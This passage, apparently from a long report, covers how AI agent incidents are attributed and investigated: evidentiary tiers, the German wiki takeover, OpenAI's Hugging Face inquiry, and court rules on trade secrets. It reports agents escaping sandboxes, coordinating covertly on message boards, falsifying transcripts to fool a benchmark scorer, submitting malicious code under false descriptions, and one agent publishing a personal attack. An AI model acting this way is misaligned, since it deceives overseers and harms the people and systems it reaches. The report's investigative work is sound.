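An evidentiary tier limits what a finding may claim given the evidence behind it. HANSARD has four tiers, each with a minimum level of preparation:

| Tier | Evidence | What it may support | Readiness needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | An account pieced together from events that occurred together | Ideas to investigate; it does not count as evidence | L0 |
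| E1 | A sealed record from one witness, with proofs of integrity and completeness | A description of what the witness recorded, and advice on repairs | L1 |
| E2 | E1, plus replays with a stated margin of error and search limit | A claim about the cause | L1 |
| E3 | E2, corroborated by independent witnesses in distinct trust domains | A claim that names a principal | L2 |

At readiness level L0, the deployer has no sealed records, so no finding can rise above E0. At L1, it has listed the channels its witnesses cover, arranged to save what a replay needs, and announced its thresholds in advance. L2 adds standing commitments with other organisations to publish the roots of their logs and to disclose entries under legal process. A deployer cannot raise its level after an incident, however thorough the investigation.

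Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes voluntary practices that three United States agencies published in October 2026. The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what their agents did. A developer that followed these practices would have done much of what L1 requires. It could not reach L2 alone, because that level also depends on other organisations' commitments.

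At E3, the investigator follows the chain of delegation from the agent to the people or organisations it acted for. HANSARD weights each party's accountability by what that party could have foreseen and whether it could have intervened. Sardianos and colleagues expect most investigations to reach only E1, and warn that naming a party on E1 evidence would produce confident misattributions.

The arithmetic supports their caution. If the prior odds that company A is responsible are 1 to 99, one log raises the probability to only 16 per cent. Two independent logs of the same quality raise it to just under 80 per cent, and three to nearly 99 per cent. If A had been one of only two suspects, a single log would have given 95 per cent. An E3 report should therefore state the number of plausible suspects, because counting trust domains is a poor substitute for estimating how likely the finding is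 to be true.

Records from two trust domains may also share a source. For example, if two websites identify an agent by the same signed card, their records are only one piece of evidence. The investigator has to trace how each record came to contain the name before counting it as separate evidence.

### The German wiki

As far as the public accounts show, none of the cases below has sealed logs with proofs of completeness, so all of them remain at E0. The operator's identity is much more certain in some cases than in others.

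DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, had received about 20 edits in ten years before agents turned it into a message board. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which relays a Reuters investigation, dates the takeover to May 2026. The researchers Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found the activity in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agents. A moderator had been deleting the pages since June, but the researchers and two colleagues rebuilt them from the edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

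The wiki held the edits and public server logs. These gave the researchers several reasons to suspect OpenAI:

- About half the usernames seemed to refer to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher".
- Much of the activity came from network addresses at Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses.
- The activity stopped abruptly after visits by people or organisations with links to known OpenAI web addresses, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

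An impostor could have chosen the usernames and rented machines from Azure, so these two clues are not independent evidence against an impostor. Using the company's name might even have attracted visitors from OpenAI. It is harder to explain why an impostor would have stopped soon afterwards. Microsoft could have helped by saying which customer had used each address, but the public case includes no such statement.

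OpenAI's own statement settled whose agents were involved. Before the researchers published their report on September 4, the company said it could not respond to findings it had not seen. The next day it acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). OpenAI could check its own records and had little reason to accept blame for someone else's agents.

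It would help to know when OpenAI reached this conclusion. Reuters reported that the company had known about the wiki for weeks. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that OpenAI had sent it an incident report on the wiki, but would not say when it received the report. If the report arrived before the researchers published their own, OpenAI had identified its agents without their help, and the two findings corroborate each other more strongly.

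Two trust domains now provide good evidence that OpenAI ran the agents. But the public has no replay showing what caused their behaviour, and only OpenAI can say which models and instructions were involved. Accounts differ even on the size of the episode. Nolan gives more than 15,000 edits, SiliconANGLE roughly 17,000 posts, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* roughly 18,000.

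### From one wiki to other websites

Other investigators used the German wiki to find more affected sites. According to Reuters, many looked for strings of data that also appeared on the wiki at about the same time. They also compared usernames and searched for work on the same obscure questions, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. In some cases, they traced the activity to Azure addresses. Their counts differed, and Reuters could not verify every claim, but all the investigators it spoke to put the number of affected sites above ten.

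A long, unusual string that appears on two sites is good evidence that the same agents visited both, but not separate evidence that they belonged to OpenAI. If the attribution of the wiki had been wrong, every attribution that depended on a matching string would have been wrong too. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers believe these agents were a different group from the Hugging Face attackers, because they had permission to use the web and did not need to escape a sandbox.

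The Wikimedia Foundation searched its own records after other organisations disclosed incidents. Its *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) describes unauthorised edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and millions of automated requests. The Foundation found no sign that agents had used its sites to coordinate and no evidence of a compromise.

The foundation says it believes the agents were OpenAI's and stresses how difficult attribution was, but it does not explain how it identified them. Readers therefore cannot tell whether it relied on the same clues as earlier investigators. The foundation can show what happened on its own servers, but its belief about who operated the agents is based only on its own records. OpenAI could strengthen or refute the finding by comparing its agents' requests with the foundation's logs. They could use private set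 intersection if neither wanted to reveal the rest of its records.

### Incidents that came to light through a report

An AI agent accessed an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, and the Australian government received a report of it in September. In a case like this, the portal's operator has the access logs, and whoever ran the agent has its transcripts. The transcripts can show what the agent was trying to do, but only the portal's logs can independently confirm which pages or accounts it reached.

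The delay of about three months puts that confirmation at risk. Access logs from June would be independent of a report written in September, even if nobody had looked at them. If the operator had already deleted them, the government would have to rely on the report. Until the portal's own records publicly confirm the details, only one party has provided evidence of what the agent did.

Anthropic's October 2026 disclosures include a clearer example of evidence from both parties. Hoefer reports that an Anthropic model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic reported this to the government, and the department said its systems had not been compromised.

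Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. The police criticised the delay.

In both cases, the company that ran the model named itself, and the recipient had its own record of what arrived. The submitted forms or the tip could be compared word for word with the model's transcript. HANSARD has no separate category for an admission, although a company that admits a mistake usually harms its own interests. An admission therefore deserves more weight than a denial, at least about whose model it was. It is weaker evidence about the cause, since a company might admit a small mistake to avoid questions about a larger one.

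### One tester and several providers

Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran tests in which models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered outside companies' systems. Three parties can hold records of such an event. The tester has the instructions and the logs of its test environment, the provider may have the model's requests and answers, and the company whose systems the model entered has its server logs.

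The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) describes disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and British government researchers about models that tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests. If the providers all learned what happened from Irregular's logs, their accounts would repeat a single source and would not corroborate one another. Each provider's own record of model calls would be independent evidence, as would the server logs of the company its model entered.

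If models from three competing companies all left the same tester's environment, an investigator should look closely at that environment before blaming the models. Replaying the incidents while varying either the model or the environment, one at a time, would help separate their effects. Without such replays and sealed logs, the public evidence stays at E0.

Identifying which company developed the model also doesn't settle who is responsible, because in these tests Irregular deployed models that other companies had developed. How responsibility is divided depends on who chose the targets, who set the network limits and who was supposed to watch the test. Investigators could establish this better from contracts and test instructions than from any transcript.

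### The Matplotlib maintainer

On February 11, 2026, an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. The maintainers had rejected a code change the agent proposed. AI Investigations reports that the agent then researched one of them and wrote the attack under its own assumed identity. When the site last reviewed the case on June 11, nobody had reliably identified who deployed the agent, and it was unclear whether the agent had acted on its own initiative.

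The post and the rejected change were public, so investigators could easily establish what the agent had published. The deployer would normally have the session transcript and the file that defined the agent's personality. Without them, an investigator cannot tell whether a person ordered the attack, encouraged it in general terms or knew nothing about it. Outsiders also cannot replay the session, because they do not have the model's settings or the text it received.

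AI Investigations lists the attribution as blocked. Applied strictly, the criteria give this case the same tier as the German wiki, even though OpenAI has admitted to running the wiki's agents and nobody knows who ran this one. The tiers don't reflect this difference because E3 includes everything E2 requires, so an investigator would have to replay the episode before naming anyone.

That standard makes sense for a claim that a company caused the harm, but it is too strict for the narrower claim that a company operated the agent. Hugging Face and OpenAI established whose agents had attacked without a replay. An investigation should grade the operator's identity separately from the cause.

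### Whether silence protects the responsible party

Under HANSARD's rule, a deployer that withholds its records may prevent a finding from reaching E3, and one that never keeps sealed records can prevent any finding from rising above E0. A careful company that meets L2 is therefore easier to name as responsible than a careless one, which gives companies a reason not to keep sealed records. A published readiness profile would expose the careless company's gaps, but a deployer like the one in the Matplotlib case might never publish a profile.

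But relaxing the rule could unfairly force a company to open its private records every time someone finds its name in a log. Hugging Face's first two guesses about the model behind its intrusion were both wrong. If it had treated either one as a finding, an innocent provider might have had to prove that its model was not involved.

Corroboration is much easier if the second source can be someone other than the suspect. In the Matplotlib case, the service that hosted the agent's account may have registration details and network addresses. If the agent used a commercial model, the provider may have a payment record. If two such records independently led to the same person, they would be strong evidence of who deployed the agent, even if that person said nothing. A deployer who ran an open-weight model at home and hid their network address would be much harder to find.

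*PeerReview* suggests that an investigator can report a known party's refusal to answer as a separate finding, without treating it as proof of guilt. The report should give the exact request, the date and any reason for the refusal. A company may have a good reason, such as a legal duty to protect its customers' data or the loss of the records before the request. Its reason for withholding a relevant fact is weaker if it can prove that fact without revealing other information.

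HANSARD's tiers limit what a technical report may claim, but they don't stop a court from considering contracts, emails or testimony. An investigator can keep E3 as the standard for naming the cause and still give a court useful information about a silent party. In the Matplotlib case, the investigator could report that an agent published the attack and that its deployer remains unknown, and list the companies likely to have records identifying the deployer.

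## Investigators admitted on the provider's terms

A provider can also let outside investigators read its confidential records on its own premises and publish their conclusions. Under this supervised access, the investigators see the raw material, but the provider limits what they may repeat. Cryptographic selective disclosure instead limits what outsiders see and proves that it comes from a sealed record. Supervised access lets investigators follow up a surprising discovery, which they couldn't do with only agreed queries. But the public has no proof that they saw the right records, or all of them.

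After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI admitted outside investigators on its own terms. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit.

### Six days at OpenAI

The researchers and OpenAI reached an agreement on July 29, 2026, and work began that evening. The first visit was planned for two days. OpenAI then invited them back on August 5 and August 15, for two days each time. According to a New York Times report that The Indian Express reprinted, the researchers could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, and they stayed until 10 each night.

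Wijk and colleagues agreed to answer seven questions. Six were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the ExploitGym benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was a reasonable question, because the benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks.

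The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the main message board. They pieced the entries together into more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for any further data. Nor could they run the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. A replay with that model was impossible at the time, but may become possible later if OpenAI keeps the encrypted copy.

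METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records. The TIME article *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) puts the cost at an estimated $400,000 in API credits. The credits made the researchers dependent on OpenAI. The model's safeguards at first hindered the analysis, as other providers' safeguards had for Hugging Face, and only OpenAI could switch them off.

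### How the account changed

The published report went through several versions as OpenAI supplied more data.

| Visit | Records available | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more; the full message board arrived late on the last day | Too little known about how OpenAI had chosen the data to draw confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so transcripts and the full board | The main types of message identified, but not how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was |
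| August 15–16 | About 1,300 transcripts and the full board | Messages matched to their authors, joint projects reconstructed, and altered transcripts found |

During the second visit, the researchers tested whether they had enough transcripts by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers traced only three of those 15 to an agent. Because the sample was so small, this result is consistent with a true share anywhere from 4 to 48 per cent. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

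OpenAI had assembled the first set by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, a method that misses whatever the searcher does not yet know about. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied every ExploitGym transcript from the relevant week that mentioned the message board. The researchers repeated their test on this larger set and traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had sent them and another six to a probable author. They concluded that the agents in the set had written well over 95 per cent of the messages, although with one message in the sample untraced, the true figure could be as low as 94.6 per cent. Many transcripts also lacked some of the agent's activity, so the researchers put their overall coverage at slightly more than 90 per cent.

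This is a practical way to estimate completeness when the entries aren't numbered, but both records came from OpenAI. If an agent's messages and transcript were both missing, the test would not reveal it. OpenAI also copied the board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board but could not rule it out.

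The transcripts show the agents losing access to Hugging Face's systems on July 13, which matches Hugging Face's record of when it shut them out. On all other points, the researchers provide only a second reading of OpenAI's own records, with no outside check. A published hash of the data OpenAI supplied would have let a court or regulator confirm later what the researchers had read, but OpenAI did not publish one.

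### Transcripts that the agents had altered

On the third visit, the researchers found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the set. All the alterations they found were small, obvious tests. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers used a model to search the transcripts and it missed several cases that they noticed in other ways.

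The agents seem to have been trying to deceive the benchmark's automated scorer, and the researchers found very little reasoning about deceiving people. Whatever the motive, a transcript that an agent can alter does not come from a witness in HANSARD's sense, and a more skilful alteration might leave no trace. The researchers think it unlikely that they missed such alterations, because they would expect to have also seen attempts of intermediate skill. A separate record outside the agents' reach, like the ledger that Dai and colleagues built, would have been a better safeguard than that inference.

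If OpenAI had ended the investigation after the second visit, the researchers would have published without knowing that any of the alterations had succeeded.

### Reading the evidence with the provider's own model

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. At 250 words a minute, a person needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens, so 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and they checked what they could by hand.

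The analysis contained serious mistakes. The model overlooked a large amount of data when preparing one chart, and nobody noticed for some time. It also reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk told the New York Times that the model's main fault was that it was "very credulous" and often swayed by the reasoning of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked for a second review, another copy of the model suggested that the first might have made the act sound too serious, since other agents had approved it.

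GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that carried out the attack, supplying about 5 per cent of the agents. Wijk and colleagues found no instance of it lying in its analysis, but they doubt they would have noticed. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". The investigators nevertheless say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI.

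The errors affect some findings more than others. The count of messages on the board relies largely on simple pattern matching, which people can check, while the findings about the agents' motives rely on the model's interpretation. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, the model labeled 97 as interested in how the scorer worked and 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and the solutions or transcripts for about 30. The researchers had no time to check these labels closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. Their disagreement with Hugging Face and OpenAI over the motive is therefore narrower than it first appears and rests on weak evidence.

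Investigators can measure this kind of error. If people check 60 randomly chosen labels and find no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 5 per cent. Investigators can also have a second model repeat the work. An open-weight model from another developer, like the one Hugging Face used, would have had no part in the incident and would be less likely to make the same mistakes.

### A scope set by the company under investigation

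OpenAI limited the scope to June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. It chose June 26 because, by its own account, an agent first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day. The researchers could not test this claim because checking for earlier access was out of scope.

The agreement also excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13. The researchers were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, or the company's response and planned repairs. They therefore had no mandate to ask why staff let the June 27 test run continue, and they could not examine whether agents had used the same board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

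Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the New York Times that the investigation covered only a small part of the events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He considered the attack on OpenAI's own systems more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the causes. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that OpenAI chose the investigators and decided what they saw. They accept that there could be legitimate reasons to limit such a large task, but not that the company should set the limits.

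OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in, supported publication, and would use what it learned to improve future investigations. It published its own report on the full two months and says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication, so their work does not confirm it.

METR defended the exercise as an excellent precedent and praised OpenAI for supplying more data when asked. But the researchers also disclosed a conflict. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Investigators who depend on future invitations have a reason to soften their criticism even if they aren't paid. The researchers stand by their main conclusions, but Cotra has since said that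 the public should not have to depend on companies volunteering for such scrutiny.

### What METR had proposed

The day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating incidents of this kind. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. Investigators would establish what the agents did, trace the behaviour back to the training that produced it, and assess whether the company's planned remedies address the cause.

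| METR's proposal | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to recreate the events | Slightly over 90 per cent of the activity on the main board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the scope |
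| For the deepest inquiries, retraining without parts of the data | Outside the scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days |

METR accepts that a shorter inquiry can give the public basic facts sooner. The August report did this well by establishing the scale of the cooperation between agents. It could not explain why the models were disposed to cooperate, because that requires the parts of the proposal that OpenAI left out.

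Another excluded question was whether the July events belonged to a broader pattern. METR already had evidence on this from its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and gave it extensive non-public information. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from sandboxes and attempts to cover their tracks. Such behaviour was not limited to one benchmark or company, but we cannot tell from a count of incidents whether the July attack had the same cause as the earlier ones.

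### The agreements of November 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the United States government.

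| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; agreed claims, models and periods only |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a second assessment still under negotiation |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
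| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

These assessors get more time than the August investigators, and access to material that the earlier agreement excluded. Apollo can examine relevant training data and query intermediate versions of models. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. But none of the four is assigned to reconstruct a particular incident. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, using Hugging Face as its example. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. Apollo's study of whether models have attempted subversion during internal use is the closest to an incident investigation, since it includes behaviour that OpenAI's monitors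 have flagged.

Mother Jones points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Each reason can be genuine, but the exception for intellectual property could cover almost anything about how OpenAI trained a model, which is where the cause of misbehaviour may lie. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it might be unfavourable. Apollo can hardly check this for material it never sees, though an enclave could sometimes test a claim about the withheld data.

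Apollo wanted more access. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo considers employee-level access necessary for a truly independent assessment. This would let assessors see all the relevant data, logs and documents, even if the developer tried to hide something unfavourable.

### Whom the investigators may question

Employees can tell an investigator which records exist. In August, conversations with OpenAI's researchers helped the outside investigators understand how the company had assembled its datasets and what might be missing from them. Employees can also explain decisions that aren't recorded in any agent's transcript, such as why no one acted on an alert.

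Under the November terms, OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may question, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with damaging information therefore cannot raise it with Apollo in confidence. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who uncovered the German wiki takeover, criticised the assessors' lack of access to OpenAI's Slack. In an incident like the July one, staff messages there might show which employees knew about the agents' message boards in May and how they responded.

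OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. It added that there are no standards for such assessments yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Some employees may be reluctant to talk anyway. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with the METR investigation. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had inappropriately shared information in an outside collaboration on safety. Justified or not, the dismissals could discourage others from speaking freely. All three regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise and say the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide.

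### What the investigators may publish

Outside evaluators of OpenAI's models have often had little control over publication. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it reported outside testers' findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant". METR (2026) published its own evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but under a non-disclosure agreement that let OpenAI's communications and legal staff review and approve the text. By contrast, the companies in the Frontier Risk Report could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR says they had no editorial control.

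The Hugging Face investigation followed a similar rule. OpenAI agreed at the outset that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information, and the two sides tried to agree on wording to mark each removal. In a statement at the top of the report, three people who saw the removed passages say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. If the two sides had failed to agree on how to describe an important removal, the statement would have had to disclose that something was missing.

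The removals still weaken parts of the report. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the researchers had to paraphrase the rest. It also removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model. The researchers first estimated that 7.5 per cent of the agents' activity was missing because of system resets, then lowered the estimate to between 3 and 4 per cent. OpenAI removed the reasons for the change as intellectual property, so outsiders cannot check whether the lower estimate is justified.

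Apollo's agreement is more detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo may publish what an OpenAI employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

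But Transluce cannot publicly share any of its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed a dangerous tendency in a model like the internal one behind the Hugging Face attack, the next company at risk would have to learn about it from OpenAI.

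## Trade secrets in court and in contracts

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lets OpenAI withhold material to protect its intellectual property. But a court can order a company to produce records it wants to withhold. The company will often object that the records contain trade secrets, meaning confidential business information that gives its owner an advantage because competitors lack it.

### The trade-secret objection

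The trade secret objection to disclosure assumes that the system's internals have commercial value, that disclosure would destroy that value, and that the court can decide the dispute without them. Wexler (2018) argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* against giving trade secrets any privilege in criminal cases. A privilege is a right to withhold evidence altogether, and at least 21 American states have written one for trade secrets into their rules of evidence. Wexler would let courts restrict how the defence uses and shares a secret, as they do with witnesses' medical records, but would not let the owner withhold it from the defence.

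Few people dispute that weights and source code have commercial value, but companies can claim trade secrecy for much more, and Wexler lists overclaiming among the harms of the trade secret privilege. A rival gains nothing from learning that a policy check ran at 10:02:14, or from seeing the hash of a model version. The New Jersey Appellate Division's decision on DNA software, *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), requires the owner to show that the information is confidential or a trade secret before the defendant has to show a need for it.

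The second premise is true of public disclosure. Holland & Knight (2026) describes a Texas lawsuit in which WorldVue filed evidence of its claimed trade secrets without protection, although it could have asked the court to seal the filing or read it in private. Its lawyers withdrew the document, which left no evidence of the secrets in the record. The judge entered judgment against WorldVue, which appealed the same day.

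Disclosure to one expert under a court order carries much less risk. Courts are reluctant to refuse access to source code unless its owner can describe a credible threat, not just a speculative one, according to *Managing source code discovery in intellectual property litigation* (Royka, 2025). The owner of a leading AI model has a stronger case than most, because a thief could run stolen weights immediately and a fine wouldn't recover them. The provider is therefore justified in keeping the weights on its own machines during an inspection, but not in refusing the inspection.

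Courts disagree most about the third premise. In a Wisconsin case that Wexler discusses, the state supreme court allowed a judge to use a secret risk score in sentencing, partly because the judge knew no more about the method than the defendant did. By the time of *Pickett*, 18 courts had refused to order an independent review of TrueAllele, the DNA program at issue in that case. The first was a Pennsylvania court in 2012, which reasoned that scientists can test whether a program is reliable without reading its code. According to the National Law Review, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit also rejected a request for the code. The court had evidence of 42 validation studies and a false-positive rate of 0.005 per cent.

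Scholars have been more receptive to Wexler's argument. Samuelson's *Questioning Trade Secret Privileges in Criminal Cases* (2017) reviewed it favourably before publication and noted that judges created the privilege in most states, so they can also correct it. The law blog Written Description (2017) praised it alongside Ram's *Innovating Criminal Justice* (2018), which argues that developers would produce good forensic tools without secrecy.

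Wexler's argument is about defendants who may lose their liberty, while most disputes over AI incidents will probably be between companies or between a company and its customers. But civil courts already order companies to disclose source code under protective orders. *Elevating Corporate Profits over Individual Liberty* (Michaels, 2023) compares criminal cases with patent litigation.

In an AI dispute, the third premise is often partly true, because an investigator can learn a great deal from logs, version records and replays without seeing the weights. But a provider that calls its weights unnecessary for this reason can't reasonably refuse to run a replay in their place.

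### How courts protect confidential evidence

A court can combine several protections, depending on what the material is and who needs to see it.

| Protection | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protective order | Recipients may use the material only for the case, and a judge can punish violations | Leaks can be hard to trace |
| Experts-only review | Named outside experts see the material, but the opposing party's staff do not | The party has to rely on its expert's reading |
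| Isolated computer | The expert works on a machine with no internet connection or removable storage | Strict rules can prevent proper testing |
| Court-appointed expert | A neutral expert examines the material and reports to the judge and both sides | Much depends on one person's choice of questions |
| De-identified sample | The company removes names and other identifying details from a selection of records | Free text may still identify people, and rare events may be missing |
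| Private review by the judge | The judge reads the material before deciding who else may see it | The judge may lack the technical knowledge |

Federal judges in the United States can appoint an expert on their own initiative, and both sides may question that expert. This would suit a provider that distrusts the other side's experts, but each side would still want to propose tests, because a neutral expert may overlook an important one.

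### Source code in State v. Pickett

In April 2017, two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police recovered two guns and a ski mask, but some of the DNA samples were unsuitable for ordinary analysis. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele program calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to it with how probable it is if an unrelated person did instead. The program linked Corey Pickett to the mask and one of the guns.

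Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code so that an expert could check whether the program did what its makers claimed. Both sides accepted that the code needed protection, but they couldn't agree on the terms.

| Term | Cybergenetics' first offer | Defence proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Place of work | Isolated computer, at a time and place chosen by the company | Isolated computer supplied by the company |
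| Supervision | Company representative and constant video recording | None specified |
| Notes | By hand only, then surrendered to the company | Notes, screenshots and short extracts for the expert's report |
| Running the code | Not possible | Any software needed for the review |
| Experts with an interest in competing products | Excluded | Excluded |
| Penalty for a breach | Automatic payment of $1,000,000 | Civil and criminal sanctions for wilful violations |

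Prosecutors later dropped some conditions, including the surrender of notes, but they kept the million-dollar penalty and wanted the defence to buy $3 million of liability insurance. The trial judge denied the defence's request. In February 2021 the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision and ordered disclosure under a protective order. It pointed out that a model order for patent cases in Northern California, which often involve enormous commercial stakes, contains no financial penalty and allows experts to print parts of the code.

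The company's own estimate of the reading time also counted against its terms. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, and its co-founder, Mark Perlin, said a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read them all. The court concluded that an expert with only a pen and paper could not review the code meaningfully.

Prosecutors relied on 36 validation studies. Two computer scientists told the court that 35 of them involved the company's current or former employees or law enforcement agencies, and Upturn, a justice group, said that all of the studies predated the version used in Pickett's case. Validation was also difficult in principle because a likelihood ratio has no true value that can be measured independently, whereas an examiner can check a breathalyser's reading against a blood test. An AI replay is easier to check because anyone can see whether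 the harmful transaction recurs.

The court's other main argument was that code reviews had found serious errors in similar programs. Reviewers of the program used by New York City's medical examiner found an undisclosed step that left some data out of the calculation and tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The city stopped using the program, which had by then played a part in thousands of prosecutions.

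The evidence about STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor, is weaker. The court wrote that STRmix had produced false results in 60 cases, but the computer scientists had written in their brief that an error affected 60 cases and required new likelihood ratios in 24 of them. The court also accepted that testing had detected the STRmix errors before anyone found them in the code. STRmix (2021) responded within two weeks that some of the briefs contained incorrect information. In a later case, the State of New Jersey accused one of the two scientists of misciting a newspaper article to exaggerate what code review had revealed.

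*Pickett* concerns new DNA software in criminal cases and requires the defendant to show a particular need, so it does not give every opponent of a software company a right to its code. Judges consider whether the request has a rational basis (including expert support), how specific it is, what protections are available, and anything else unique to the case. The court did not find TrueAllele unreliable.

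The court ordered the company to disclose its test records, bug reports and change logs as well as the code. Records like these might help an AI investigator more than the weights would. A change log could show whether a provider updated its model during the weeks in question, and a bug report might describe the same failure in another customer's product.

### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

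In April 2019, a Tesla using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system drove through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour. Its driver had bent down to look for his phone. According to Carrier Management (2026), the crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend. The car had recorded what its cameras detected, but Tesla said for years that it did not have the data.

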